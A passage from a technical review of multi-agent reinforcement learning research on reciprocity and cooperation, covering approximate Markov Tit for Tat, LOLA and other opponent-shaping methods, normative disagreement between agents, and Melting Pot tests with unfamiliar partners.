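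The comparison does not isolate the effect of judging moves by their consequences, because Grim Trigger, unlike the agent, also never forgives. But even an agent that punished every unexpected step only briefly would spend much of the game punishing a cooperative partner. Retaliation is useful to an agent meeting strangers only if it can tell which unexpected steps are harmful.

### Training a selfish learner against the agent

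Lerer and Peysakhovich also fixed one player's strategy in Coins and trained a new agent to maximise its own points against it. The new agent learned to take every coin when its partner was an unconditional cooperator. It did the same with a selfish partner, but more slowly, because a trained selfish player leaves few coins for a beginner to find. Against approximate Markov Tit for Tat, the new agent learned to cooperate, and both players ended up with more points.

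This is the second test of clarity proposed earlier, in which a learner must discover from experience how the agent responds. It also tests safety, since the learner was free to look for weaknesses and didn't find one that earned more reward than cooperation. The evidence comes from one game and one kind of learner. An attempt to repeat the experiment in Pong failed because the learning algorithm was unstable under the required settings. The learner also needed many games to adapt, whereas the agent's intended partner plays only one.

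### How unfamiliar the partners were

The main tests involved four strategies, all built from the same two training procedures. A cooperative partner had learned to maximise the sum of the points, as the agent had, and a selfish partner was much like the agent's own punishment policy. No partner had learned to extort, test the agent's limits or apologise, and none came from another research group with its own idea of cooperation. The results therefore show that the agent copes with small differences between training runs, but provide little evidence about partners with a different kind of strategy. Later researchers assembled much larger sets of partners kept out of training.

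The agent also has to see every move its partner makes, know the partner's rewards and have an accurate simulator of the game. Several later designs are meant to work without some of these.

### Judging a partner by one's own rewards

*Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) proposes an agent that decides whether to cooperate using only its own rewards. It cooperates while its average reward is above a threshold and plays selfishly while the average is below it. The threshold lies between the average reward the agent would get if both players cooperated and the average it would get if it cooperated with a selfish partner.

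The test game was Fishery, in which two players on opposite sides of a lake cannot see each other. Young fish are worth 1 point. Those that swim across the lake mature and are worth 3, so cooperating means letting the young fish go. The agent cooperated with cooperators and quickly limited its losses against defectors, although it never saw its partners' actions.

Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that, in the long run, cooperating with this agent pays better than holding the agent's average below the threshold. The proof requires a game in which long-run averages do not depend on where the players start. It does not cover how quickly the agent reacts to defection, and in the prisoner's dilemma the delay can be considerable. If the threshold is 2.7, a little below the 3 points a round from mutual cooperation, then after 100 rounds of mutual cooperation it takes 12 defections in a row to bring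 the agent's average below 2.7. This delay grows with the number of rounds the two have cooperated.

Forgiveness also works differently. If the partner defects in the first round, the agent's average is 0. The partner then has to cooperate for two rounds while the agent defects, giving the agent 5 points each round, before the average passes 2.7. Peysakhovich and Lerer call such compensation "giving flowers to apologize". Approximate Markov Tit for Tat requires no compensation and forgives after k steps.

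Luck can also mislead an agent that judges its partner by results. In ordinary Pong, this simpler agent did about as well as approximate Markov Tit for Tat, with 0, −4.6 and 3.3 on the three measures. Peysakhovich and Lerer then changed the penalty for conceding a point from a certain loss of 2 to a one-in-ten chance of losing 20. The average loss is the same, but a selfish partner can score several times before the agent loses any points. Over 1,000 steps, the agent's Safety fell to −12.2 and its IncentC to −5.7, while approximate Markov Tit for Tat got −3.1 and 2.5. They concluded that agents will need to combine both kinds of evidence.

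### Learning how to reciprocate

Both of these agents switch between two fixed policies using hand-written rules. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) instead rewarded agents for reciprocating. Their "imitator" learns to estimate how much each of its partner's actions raises or lowers the imitator's future reward. It is then penalized by the squared difference between how kindly the partner has recently treated it and how kindly it has treated the partner. The imitator trains alongside an ordinary selfish learner.

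Eccles and colleagues also based their design on Axelrod's four properties, but redefined them. An imitator counts as nice if it does not behave antisocially at the start of training, since otherwise the selfish learner might never discover cooperation. An agent could meet this standard and still defect first against a stranger after training. An imitator is clear if it responds within a single game, and forgiving if it gives old offences less weight than recent ones.

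Groups of four imitators and one selfish learner did much better than groups of selfish learners in two games about shared resources. In one game, someone has to clean a river, for no reward, before apples will grow for everyone. The cooperation lasted only while the imitators were there. When Eccles and colleagues put several copies of the trained selfish learner together and let them keep learning, the copies soon stopped contributing.

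In Coins, the imitators induced more cooperation than selfish training did, but less than approximate Markov Tit for Tat. Eccles and colleagues believe the older agent did better because it was clearer. It switches between two distinct policies, so a learner can easily connect a defection with the response. Their explanation is plausible, but they built their own version of Coins and made no numerical comparison. Clarity was also not the only difference, since approximate Markov Tit for Tat had ready-made policies and direct knowledge of its partner's rewards.

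*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) describes a later agent that also keeps a running account, modelled on the debit. The agent adds up how much the partner's actions have changed its expected reward and subtracts how much its own actions have changed the partner's. If the balance is positive, it earns a bonus for helping the partner, and if the balance is negative, it earns one for harming the partner. It therefore returns favours as well as punishing offences, whereas approximate Markov Tit for Tat only punishes.

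*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) removed the need to know the partner's rewards. Its agent predicts how the partner will reply to each of its possible moves, then estimates the partner's reward as what it would itself expect to receive in the partner's place. The agent learns a cooperative policy by adding this estimate to its own expected reward, and a hostile policy by subtracting it. It learns both at once and switches between them using a simplified version of the rule in approximate Markov Tit for Tat. A single such agent led standard learners to cooperate when they would otherwise have ended up defecting, even while both sides were still learning.

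The agent can imagine itself in the partner's place only if both have the same moves and rank the outcomes in the same order, though the sizes of their payoffs may differ. An agent cannot always assume this about a stranger. The standard learners also adapted to the agent during training, so their cooperation does not show how a partner that had already finished training would treat it in a first game.

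### Partners that are still learning

When both agents can change their policies during play, a single move is even less informative, because a partner may do harm simply through inexperience. Clifton and Riché's *Towards cooperation in learning games* introduces learning Tit for Tat, an agent designed for this situation. It treats a partner as cooperative if the partner is learning to maximise a welfare function, which combines both players' payoffs into one measure of how good an outcome is. The simplest is the sum of the payoffs.

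The agent fits two models to the partner's recent actions. One assumes that the partner is learning to maximise the welfare function, and the other can fit almost any behaviour. If the flexible model explains the actions significantly better, the agent concludes that the partner is defecting, spends the next game minimising the partner's reward, and then cooperates again.

Two copies of learning Tit for Tat learned to cooperate fully in both the prisoner's dilemma and Coins. Clifton and Riché also built an exploiter that simulated the agent's test and defected whenever it expected to go unpunished. In the long run it cooperated too, but over only 4,000 steps, cheating gave a small advantage. With mutual cooperation worth −1 a round and mutual defection −2, the two designers' best choices gave −1.23 to the one using learning Tit for Tat and −1.08 to the other. An ordinary selfish learner did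 not learn to cooperate, unlike the one in the earlier Coins experiment. The agent kept punishing it, and both did badly.

The test also depends on the agent's assumption that a cooperative partneruses the same learning algorithm as itself, with one unknown setting. In an earlier draft, *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, Clifton and Riché warned that the agent could mistake a partner that took a different but equally good path to a coin for a defector. They avoided this by training the policies to stay somewhat random, so that no path would look very surprising. The same problem made Grim Trigger fail, and it can arise in any agent that compares a stranger's behaviour with its own idea of cooperation.

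### Two nice agents with different standards

A partner that takes a different but equally good path does no harm. But agents can also disagree about which outcome they should cooperate to reach. Each may then be nice by its own standards and still see the other as the first to defect.

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a game in which two players choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. Each cell below gives the first player's payoff, then the second's.

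| | Second player: Bach | Second player: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| First player: Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First player: Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose the first player's designer thinks a fair agent should maximise the total payoff. Bach gives 4 + 1 = 5 and Stravinsky gives 2 + 2 = 4, so this agent chooses Bach. The second player's designer thinks a fair agent should maximise the payoff of whoever gets less. The worse-off player gets 1 from Bach and 2 from Stravinsky, so this agent chooses Stravinsky. Both principles are impartial, since swapping the players' names would not change either choice. When the agents meet, they go to different concerts and both get 0. Over ten rounds they get nothing, when they could have had 40 and 10 points by always choosing Bach, or 20 each by always choosing Stravinsky.

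Neither player is trying to exploit the other, and neither gains from the mismatch. Under a third principle, maximising the product of the payoffs, they would toss a coin that both can see and go to the same concert. Their average payoffs would be 3 and 1.5, but this works only if both have adopted the principle.

Axelrod's properties are of limited help when agents disagree about what counts as cooperation. An agent that starts by cooperating does so by its own standard. If it also retaliates, it may punish a partner for behaving fairly by another standard. After forgiving the partner, it goes back to the behaviour that caused the trouble. Axelrod's game avoids this problem because its payoffs are symmetric and it has one obvious cooperative outcome, 3 points each, so everyone agrees on which move is the defection.

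Stastny and colleagues tested this with versions of approximate Markov Tit for Tat that used different welfare functions. In the prisoner's dilemma and Coins, separately trained agents generally cooperated with each other. The researchers then built an unequal version of Coins. The players can collect some coins only together, which gives the highest total but benefits one player more. Each player can also take other coins for itself, which can even out the division. The next table gives results for separately trained agents. A score of 1 is the best possible result under one of the two welfare functions, and 0 means cooperation failed.

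| First player's aim | Partner: highest total | Partner: less inequality | Partner: accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Less inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Cooperation nearly collapsed when the first player wanted the highest total and its partner wanted less inequality, but not when they swapped aims. This is probably because each player's aim favoured that player in the pairing that failed. In the reverse pairing, the player who gained more from the joint coins was the one who cared about equality, so each was willing to accept less than the other would have allowed it. When different aims did lead to conflict, the agents classified some of their partner's fair-minded moves as defections and punished them.

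The agents in the "accepts either" row and column know both welfare functions. Before punishing a partner, they check whether its behaviour fits the other function, and if it does, they choose again at random which function to follow. Making just one of the two players accept either function raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which player it was. The designers still had to list the acceptable functions in advance, so an agent would not recognise a fair partner whose function was missing from the list.

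A flexible agent can also be exploited. If it accepts either division, it will end up with the more equal one whenever its partner accepts nothing else, even if it prefers the one with the higher total. Each designer therefore has a reason to build an agent that insists on its preferred division, and two such agents may fail to cooperate at all. Stastny and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between cooperating with many kinds of partner and being hard to exploit. Designers could avoid the trade-off by agreeing on a welfare function beforehand, as Clifton and Riché recommend, but only if they know whose agents theirs will meet.

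## Agents that learn to cooperate by influencing their partners

Lerer and Peysakhovich wrote their agent's rules for retaliation and forgiveness by hand, because selfish training did not produce them. Other researchers have kept the selfish goal but made the agent account for how its behaviour affects what a learning partner learns. Such an agent can discover that reciprocity increases its own reward.

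### Why selfish learners usually end up defecting

Most of the repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments below use the payoffs T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1, or the same payoffs shifted by a constant. With these payoffs, cooperating always lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises its partner's by 2.

Suppose an agent responds only to its partner's last move, and let r be how much the partner's cooperation raises the probability that the agent cooperates next. Tit for Tat has an r of 1, and an agent that ignores its partner has an r of 0. The partner gives up 1 point by cooperating and gains an average of 2r points in the next round. If the next round's points count w times as much as this round's, cooperating is worthwhile only when 2wr is greater than 1. At w = 0.96, r has to be above about 0.52.

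Learners usually start with nearly random policies, so r is near 0 for both. Defecting therefore earns more, and each learns to defect in every situation. If one became more responsive, the other would have a reason to cooperate. But an independent learner treats its partner's policy as fixed, so its updates don't account for this effect on the partner.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, trained 50 pairs of such learners with w = 0.96. The learners averaged 0.02 points a round, where mutual defection gives 0 and mutual cooperation gives 1. (The paper's payoffs were 2 points lower throughout, so the scores given here have 2 added.) *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that independent reinforcement learning also drives language models towards defection in several social dilemmas. The Q-learners described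 earlier that learn Win-Stay Lose-Shift are one exception.

### Counting the partner's next update

Foerster and colleagues proposed learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA). A LOLA agent estimates how well it would do after its partner's next learning step, rather than against the partner's current policy.

Let a and b be numbers that set the agent's policy and the partner's policy, and let V₁ and V₂ be the total payoffs that the agent and the partner can expect. An ordinary learner changes a in proportion to

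∂V₁/∂a,

the effect of a on its own payoff. A LOLA agent changes a in proportion to

∂V₁/∂a + η × (∂V₁/∂b) × (∂²V₂/∂a∂b).

Here η is the size of the partner's learning step. The last factor is how much a change in the agent's policy alters the direction in which the partner learns, and ∂V₁/∂b is how much the agent gains if the partner moves that way. When a policy consists of several numbers, the formula sums these products over them.

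In the simplified example, a is the agent's responsiveness r and b is the partner's chance of cooperating. Raising r makes cooperation more attractive to the partner, and the agent benefits when the partner cooperates, so the extra term is positive. It pushes the agent towards reciprocity even while r is too low for the partner to gain by cooperating.

The formula relies on several assumptions:

- The partner learns by taking small steps that raise its own payoff, and ignores the fact that the agent is learning.
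- The agent knows the partner's payoffs, its learning rate and the numbers that set its policy.
- The steps are small enough for a straight-line approximation to be accurate.

Pairs of LOLA agents averaged 0.94 points a round, and most learned something close to Tit for Tat. Foerster and colleagues also trained different kinds of learners against each other. "Second-order" LOLA assumes that its partner uses LOLA.

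| Learner | Partner | Learner's score | Partner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| LOLA | Ordinary | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| LOLA | LOLA | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| LOLA | Second-order LOLA | 0.86 | 0.83 |

An ordinary learner did far better with a LOLA partner than with another ordinary learner, though the LOLA agent scored higher than its partner. When a second-order LOLA agent tried to outguess a LOLA agent, both did slightly worse.

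In Coins, ordinary learners picked up coins of both colours indiscriminately, while about 80 per cent of the coins that LOLA agents collected were their own colour. When the agents had to infer each other's policies from their moves, this fell to about 60 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected from taking every coin. Knowing the partner's policy therefore mattered in this more complex game, and an agent wouldn't know a stranger's policy.

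Another weakness of LOLA is that when both players use it, each wrongly assumes that the other is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) links this inconsistency to "arrogant" behaviour, in which each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) found that LOLA also often ends in unconditional defection when the policies are neural networks. Two networks that behave identically can change in very different ways after one LOLA update, because the update depends on the networks' parameters. Zhao and colleagues' version limits how far each update can change the agent's behaviour, and it learned reciprocity more reliably.

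### How extortion can lead to cooperation

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) explained why agents that anticipate their partners' learning end up cooperating. The learning-aware agent plays a long series of games with the same partner. An ordinary learner updates its policy after each batch of games, but the learning-aware agent updates only at the end of the series, so it can discover how its behaviour in early games affects what the partner does later.

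Their explanation has three steps:

1. **A partner that adapts can be extorted.** Against ordinary learners, the learning-aware agent learned a strategy much like Press and Dyson's, which makes cooperation the partner's best reply but takes the larger share. It learned this even if it started out always defecting.
2. **Mutual extortion pushes both players towards cooperation.** When two of these extortioners trained against each other, each faced a partner that rewarded it for cooperating more. Both gradually became cooperative.
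3. **A mixed population supplies both pressures.** Ordinary learners give an agent a reason to move from defection to extortion, and other learning-aware agents give it a reason to move from extortion to cooperation. Agents trained in a mixed group learned to cooperate with each other, but a group made up only of learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection.

The second step is consistent with the earlier finding that two copies of an extortionate strategy end up defecting forever, because those copies had fixed strategies, while these agents kept changing theirs.

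A group made up only of learning-aware agents fails to cooperate because no agent's policy changes during a series of games. An agent that tries reciprocity therefore never has a partner that learns to cooperate in response.

Meulemans and colleagues used the same account to explain LOLA. A LOLA agent simulates an ordinary learner that starts from its real partner's current policy. If it simulates only a few learning steps, the simulated partner still resembles the real one, which is also trying to extort, so both incentives are present. If it simulates many steps, the simulated partner becomes easy to extort, and only the incentive to extort remains. Pairs of LOLA agents that simulated 20 steps scored low because each tried to extort the other. When the researchers froze one of these agents and trained a new ordinary learner against it, the learner gave in to the extortion.

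They then repeated the experiment with neural networks that did not know what kind of partner they faced. The same training led these agents to cooperate with each other but extort ordinary learners. They first shaped the ordinary learners into defecting less, then exploited them towards the end of the series.

### Adapting to a partner within one game

Meulemans and colleagues still needed two kinds of agent that learned at different speeds. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) removed this distinction. Its agents are sequence models, neural networks that choose each move using the whole history of the current game. Such a network can adapt to its partner during a game without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning.

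Each game lasted 100 rounds. A learning agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a strategy with a one-round memory, whose five cooperation probabilities were each drawn at random between 0 and 1. The agent had to work out from its partner's moves which kind of partner it faced.

Weis and colleagues tried two training methods. One was A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The other, Predictive Policy Improvement, trains a network to predict the next move and reward, then uses it to simulate 15 rounds ahead before each choice. They first trained the network on 200,000 games between random strategies, then trained it in 30 phases, adding 20,000 new games each time.

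With both methods, learning agents that trained together came to cooperate with each other. The results are averages over 10 training runs, each from a different random starting point.

Two further experiments removed parts of the set-up, and both ended in mutual defection:

- **Telling the agent who its partner was.** At the start of each game, the agent received the random strategy's five probabilities or a signal that its partner was another learner. It no longer had to identify its partner during the game.
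- **Removing the random strategies.** The agents played only against another learner, so they had little reason to learn how to adapt to different partners. For Predictive Policy Improvement, the researchers also replaced the initial games with random sequences of moves. That change can't explain the whole result, because A2C had no initial games and its agents defected too.

Weis and colleagues then tested each step of the explanation separately. An agent trained only against random strategies learned to identify an unfamiliar strategy and switch to the best reply to it within a game. They stopped training this agent and trained a second one against it, and the second learned to extort the first. They then trained two extorting agents against each other, and both became more cooperative, first within games and then across training.

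The last step was less reliable with A2C. Pairs of extortioners moved towards cooperation at first, but some later returned to mutual defection, depending on the seed. The A2C extortioner earned about 1.25 points a round against its frozen victim, more than the 1 point from mutual cooperation.

In a sense, the random strategies test how the agent treats unfamiliar partners, since it is very unlikely to face the same five probabilities twice. The agent adapts well to them, but usually by defecting. Partway through training, the agents defected heavily once they had identified a partner that did not resemble Tit for Tat.

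The simplified example suggests why. In a long game, cooperating with a partner that responds only to the agent's last move scores more than defecting if r is above 1/2. If the two probabilities that determine r are random, r is above 1/2 only one time in eight. An agent can therefore score very well with strangers and still cooperate with few of them.

### Imagining the partner's rewards

Reciprocal Q-augmentation, the design by Morri and colleagues introduced earlier, influences its partner without modelling how the partner learns. Its cooperative policy values each move as

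own expected reward + α × own expected reward with the two players' moves swapped.

The second part is the agent's estimate of the partner's reward, and the designer chooses its weight, α. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. For a single round with α = 1, the values are:

| | Partner expected to cooperate | Partner expected to defect |
|---|---|---|
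| Agent cooperates | 3 + 3 = 6 | 0 + 4 = 4 |
| Agent defects | 4 + 0 = 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

Cooperating has the higher value in both columns, so two such agents cooperate readily, but each would also keep cooperating with a defector. In the experiments, pairs of these agents quickly reached full cooperation and stayed there. A selfish learner trained with PPO, another standard reinforcement learning algorithm, exploited the cooperative agent, earning 3.7 points a round while the agent earned 0.7.

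The full design prevents this by switching to its hostile policy when the partner defects. It decides when to switch much as approximate Markov Tit for Tat does, except that it adds up the agent's losses from the partner's moves instead of the partner's gains, and it punishes for a fixed number of rounds.

| Pair | Combined points per round |
|---|---|
| Two PPO learners | 2 |
| Cooperative-only agent and PPO learner | 4.4 |
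| Switching agent, trained beforehand and frozen, and PPO learner | 5.99 |
| Switching agent, still learning, and PPO learner | 5.99 |
| Highest possible | 6 |

The frozen agent had trained only with a copy of itself, so the PPO learner was a new partner. This is the test of clarity proposed earlier, and the learner almost always ended up cooperating. The same test had the opposite result in Weis and colleagues' experiment, where the frozen agent could adapt to its partner but had never learned to make a partner worse off for exploiting it.

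Retaliation was less useful in a small version of the river-cleaning game, where the players mainly need to coordinate who cleans and who picks apples. Two PPO learners earned a combined 14 points, while a PPO learner paired with the switching agent earned a combined 16, and one paired with the cooperative-only agent earned 18. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The switching agent got its partner to clean more, but also tried to freeze it with a beam about 60,000 times during training, compared with 11,000 times when two cooperative agents played each other.

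### Cooperating with peers without being nice

These agents usually retaliate when a partner defects, but they are not reliably nice, which in Axelrod's sense means never defecting first. The best reply to an unconditional cooperator is to defect in every round, but an agent can distinguish such a partner from Tit for Tat only by defecting. An agent that seeks the best reply to each partner therefore has a reason to defect first as a test.

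An agent can lose very little by testing its partner. In a 100-round game with the payoffs T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1, an agent that defects once against Tit for Tat and then cooperates loses 1 point. If the partner is an unconditional cooperator, the agent can gain 99 points by exploiting it for the rest of the game. If all partners are one of these two types, the test raises the agent's expected score whenever more than 1 per cent of them are unconditional cooperators. The agent would lose much more by testing Grim Trigger, but a random draw of five probabilities almost never produces a strategy that severe.

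Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, observed this kind of exploitation. They trained Shaper, a learning-aware agent that remembers its earlier games with the same partner. When they froze the partner's policy, Shaper defected if that policy was to always cooperate. In Coins, Shaper scored 4.63 points a game against an ordinary learner, which lost 3.35. Two ordinary learners playing each other scored 0.47 and 0.26, so Shaper gained at its partner's expense.

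Other learning-aware agents do cooperate with unconditional cooperators. In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) describe a learning rule that builds reciprocity into training. The rule makes an agent more likely to help its partner when the agent's recent moves have led to better results than it expected, and more likely to harm its partner when the results have been worse. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents behaved much like Tit for Tat. In Coins, they cooperated with unconditional cooperators and with each other, and unconditional defectors could not exploit them.

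One likely reason for the difference is that Duque and colleagues trained their agents against current and earlier versions of themselves. Those partners would often have punished exploitation, so the agents had less chance to learn that some partners never punish it.

Even these agents were not nice in every game. In a negotiation game where each player repeatedly claims a share of several items, pairs of them claimed too much at first and only gradually moved towards cooperation, which is not visible in their final cooperation rate alone. An unfamiliar partner that retaliated permanently against the first excessive claim would never reach the cooperative stage.

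Retaliation can also fade if training continues for too long. In *LOQA*, Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024) trained agents to influence partners that favour moves with higher expected rewards. The agents learned a policy close to Tit for Tat, but eventually almost every training game consisted only of cooperation. They then became less likely to retaliate, because they rarely met the defections that would have reinforced retaliation. An agent can therefore look equally cooperative with its peers at two points in training but be easier for a newcomer to exploit at the later one.

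There is less evidence on forgiveness. LOLA agents generally return to cooperation after a round in which they defected and their partner cooperated, as Tit for Tat does. This helps when a partner defects once and then cooperates while being punished, but two agents close to Tit for Tat can still fall into alternating retaliation after a slip. The further their probabilities of cooperating are from 0 and 1, the sooner chance will end the alternation. Inserting a single defection into games between trained agents would directly measure whether and how quickly they return to cooperation.

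### Pairing agents from separate training runs

Agents that train together may learn to cooperate through habits that only they share. Pairing agents from separate training runs is a better test of whether they can cooperate with unfamiliar partners, and pairing agents trained with different algorithms is better still.

Several experiments pair players that use different learning algorithms but let them adapt to each other. Foerster and colleagues ran a tournament between LOLA and several older learning algorithms, with 1,000 games of 200 rounds, and LOLA had the highest average score. Meulemans and colleagues' agents also led agents trained with another learning-aware method, M-FOS, to cooperate. These results show that an agent can influence an unfamiliar kind of learner given enough games, but they don't show how the two would behave when they first meet.

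Aghajohari and colleagues instead trained ten LOQA agents separately, then tested them in a league, measuring their average reward per step in a 3 × 3 version of Coins. LOQA agents earned 0.3 with each other, compared with 0.35 for two unconditional cooperators. Against unconditional defectors they earned −0.05, close to the expected reward of 0 when both players take every coin. Agents trained with Zhao and colleagues' version of LOLA did about as well against defectors, at −0.03.

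Duque and colleagues used a similar league, pairing ten separately trained agents of one type with ten of another. Their agents' cooperation with each other was therefore not limited to partners from the same training run. But agents trained with the same algorithm, game and rewards are likely to learn similar ways of cooperating, and Coins has only one obvious way to cooperate.

Khan and colleagues ran the clearest test across algorithms. Their game puts the prisoner's dilemma on an 8 × 8 grid, where each player collects "cooperate" and "defect" coins. The mix of coins a player has collected sets its probability of cooperating when the two interact. The players were Shaper, M-FOS and the Good Shepherd, a simpler learning-aware agent without Shaper's memory of earlier games. Training had ended, but Shaper and M-FOS could still use their memory to adapt. The table shows the points per game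 that the agent in each row earned with the partner in each column, averaged over five seeds.

| Agent | With Shaper | With M-FOS | With the Good Shepherd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper | 16.48 | 7.32 | 28.61 |
| M-FOS | 5.08 | 16.25 | 1.35 |
| Good Shepherd | 20.23 | 1.91 | 0 |

Shaper and M-FOS had both learned to influence their partners. Each earned about 16 points when paired with its own kind, but when they were paired with each other, Shaper earned 7.32 and M-FOS earned 5.08. Their average of 6.20 was little better than the 5.56 points that two ordinary learners each earned in the same game.

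An agent's results with its own kind can also underestimate how well it does with other kinds. Two Good Shepherds earned nothing from each other, yet a Good Shepherd and Shaper earned more together than any other pair in the table. The Good Shepherd did almost as badly with M-FOS as with its own kind, so its good result with Shaper depended on that pairing. Khan and colleagues report points but not how each agent responded to cooperation and defection, so the table cannot show whether differences in niceness, retaliation, forgiveness or clarity caused these results.

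## Tests with partners never met in training

A held-out partner is one that an agent never met during training. To test an agent with such partners, researchers stop its training, pair it with them and measure how well both sides do. The agent can still respond to what happens during the game, but it cannot practise with the partner first. Its designers also should not have adjusted it after seeing its results with those partners, since they could then tailor the agent to them by hand.

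Agents that cooperate well in self-play may depend on habits that only their training partners share. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, trained a group of seven agents on the river-cleaning game, rewarding each for the whole group's success. The agents averaged 188.6 points each when they played together, but only 13.5 when copies of a single member filled all seven places. The original members had probably divided the work, with some cleaning the river while others picked apples, so a group of only cleaners or only pickers would do badly.

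An agent may still play a long game with a new partner, which is the situation approximate Markov Tit for Tat was designed for. Results from long games are weak evidence of how an agent acts in a single meeting. For example, an agent that always defects in the first round and cooperates from then on will reach mutual cooperation with a Tit for Tat partner in 98 rounds out of 100. If the game lasts only one round, the agent defects. The tests below all involve repeated play.

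### A different list of criteria

Axelrod's properties describe how an agent behaves. Powers and Shoham (2004), in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, instead set standards for what a learning algorithm should earn. After enough rounds, it should very probably come within a small margin, ε, of each of these:

- **Targeted optimality:** against any opponent in a chosen target class, the payoff of the best reply to that opponent.
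- **Compatibility:** against its own copy, the payoff of a Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players. (In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's.)
- **Safety:** against any opponent at all, the most that a player can guarantee itself. In the prisoner's dilemma this is 1 point a round, which a player gets by always defecting.

Tit for Tat does well on two of these. Without errors, it earns 3 points a round with a copy of itself, and in a long game with a constant defector its average approaches 1. But it fails targeted optimality if the target class includes unconditional cooperators, because it earns 3 points a round with them when constant defection would earn 5. Every other nice agent has the same problem, since only a defection can reveal that a partner cooperates unconditionally.

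Powers and Shoham's original target class was opponents who choose their moves with the same probabilities in every round. Defection is the best reply to all of them, so Always Defect meets the targeted optimality and safety standards. It also meets the compatibility standard if only equilibria of the single-round game count, because mutual defection is the only one. In *Learning Against Opponents with Bounded Memory* (2005), they widened the class to opponents who respond to recent rounds. This class includes Tit for Tat, and cooperation is the best reply to some of its members. The learner still cannot be nice, because it must exploit unconditional cooperators.

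Generosity conflicts with safety. An agent that always overlooks a fraction q of its partner's defections earns 1 − q points a round from a constant defector, so it is safe only if q is no larger than ε. An agent can avoid this conflict by becoming less generous when a partner keeps defecting. The conflict over niceness can't be avoided in a similar way.

Powers and Shoham's list is useful because it makes a designer state which opponents the agent should handle. However, it ignores what the partner earns, so an algorithm can meet all three standards and produce very little cooperation.

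### How Melting Pot works

Melting Pot is a set of multi-agent games that DeepMind researchers built to test agents with unfamiliar partners. The agents being tested are the focal population, and the unfamiliar partners are the background population. Developers can train the focal agents in a game's environment for as long as they like, but these agents meet the background population only in the test. A scenario is an environment combined with a particular background population.

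Leibo and colleagues trained the background agents, or bots, by rewarding them for particular behaviours, such as collecting the items that stand for cooperation. For more complicated behaviour, such as cooperating until somebody defects on it, a short program switches a bot between several trained skills.

When the tested agents outnumber the bots, the scenario is in resident mode and tests whether the agents keep cooperating with a few newcomers present. In visitor mode the bots are the majority, and the tested agents have to fit in with them. In a further test, copies of one agent fill every place, as in the river-cleaning example.

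The main measure is the average number of points per tested agent, leaving out the bots' points. Leibo and colleagues rescaled it so that 0 is the worst result among the agents compared and 1 is the best. The worst result often comes from an agent that moves at random, and the best often comes from an "exploiter", an agent trained on the test scenario itself.

In the prisoner's dilemma environment, eight players collect red items, which stand for defection, and green items, which stand for cooperation. When one player hits another with a beam, the two play a round using what they have collected. A player with three green items and one red one counts as cooperating with probability 3/4. The payoffs in 2021 were the same as Axelrod's, except that T was 4. Players can recognise each other by colour and may meet several times in an episode.

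### Prosocial agents with unfamiliar partners

Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three learning algorithms and with a prosocial version of each, in which the agents shared their rewards. The table gives points per tested agent, averaged here over the three algorithms. The last column gives the exploiter's score.

| Partners | Selfish agents | Prosocial agents | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
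| Training partners | 7.2 | 20.5 | – |
| Copies of one agent | 7.1 | 19.8 | – |
| Seven unconditional cooperators, one tested agent | 26.8 | 5.7 | 55.7 |
| Two unconditional cooperators, six tested agents | 10.8 | 13.1 | 11.5 |
| Two defectors, six tested agents | 7.2 | 6.4 | 7.8 |
| Four bots that seek out cooperators, four tested agents | 7.9 | 3.3 | 10.1 |
| Seven bots that retaliate after two defections, one tested agent | 44.1 | 8.8 | 60.8 |
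| Seven bots that retaliate after one defection, one tested agent | 29.2 | 8.7 | 36.8 |

With their training partners, the prosocial agents earned almost three times as much as the selfish agents, but they earned less than the selfish agents in five of the six scenarios with bots. Leibo and colleagues blame similar drops in some other games on training that taught prosocial agents only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them.

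Exploitation can't explain the result with seven unconditional cooperators, because they exploited nobody. The prosocial visitor earned 5.7 points among them, compared with 20.5 among its training partners. One possible reason is that green items run short when everyone wants them. Another is the rule that whoever earned less in a round leaves the game for 200 of the episode's 1,000 steps. In a tie, the player who was hit leaves. A visitor that consistently cooperates can therefore still miss most of the episode if the bots hit it with the beam first.

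The same rule helps defectors. A player who defects on a cooperator earns 4 points, keeps its items and can go straight to the next bot, while its victim is out of the game. The retaliating bots were also poor deterrents because, once provoked, they defected on everyone, including each other, so the player who had provoked them received only part of the punishment. In a two-player game, Grim Trigger punishes only the player who defected, but retaliation in a group has to be aimed at that player to have the same effect.

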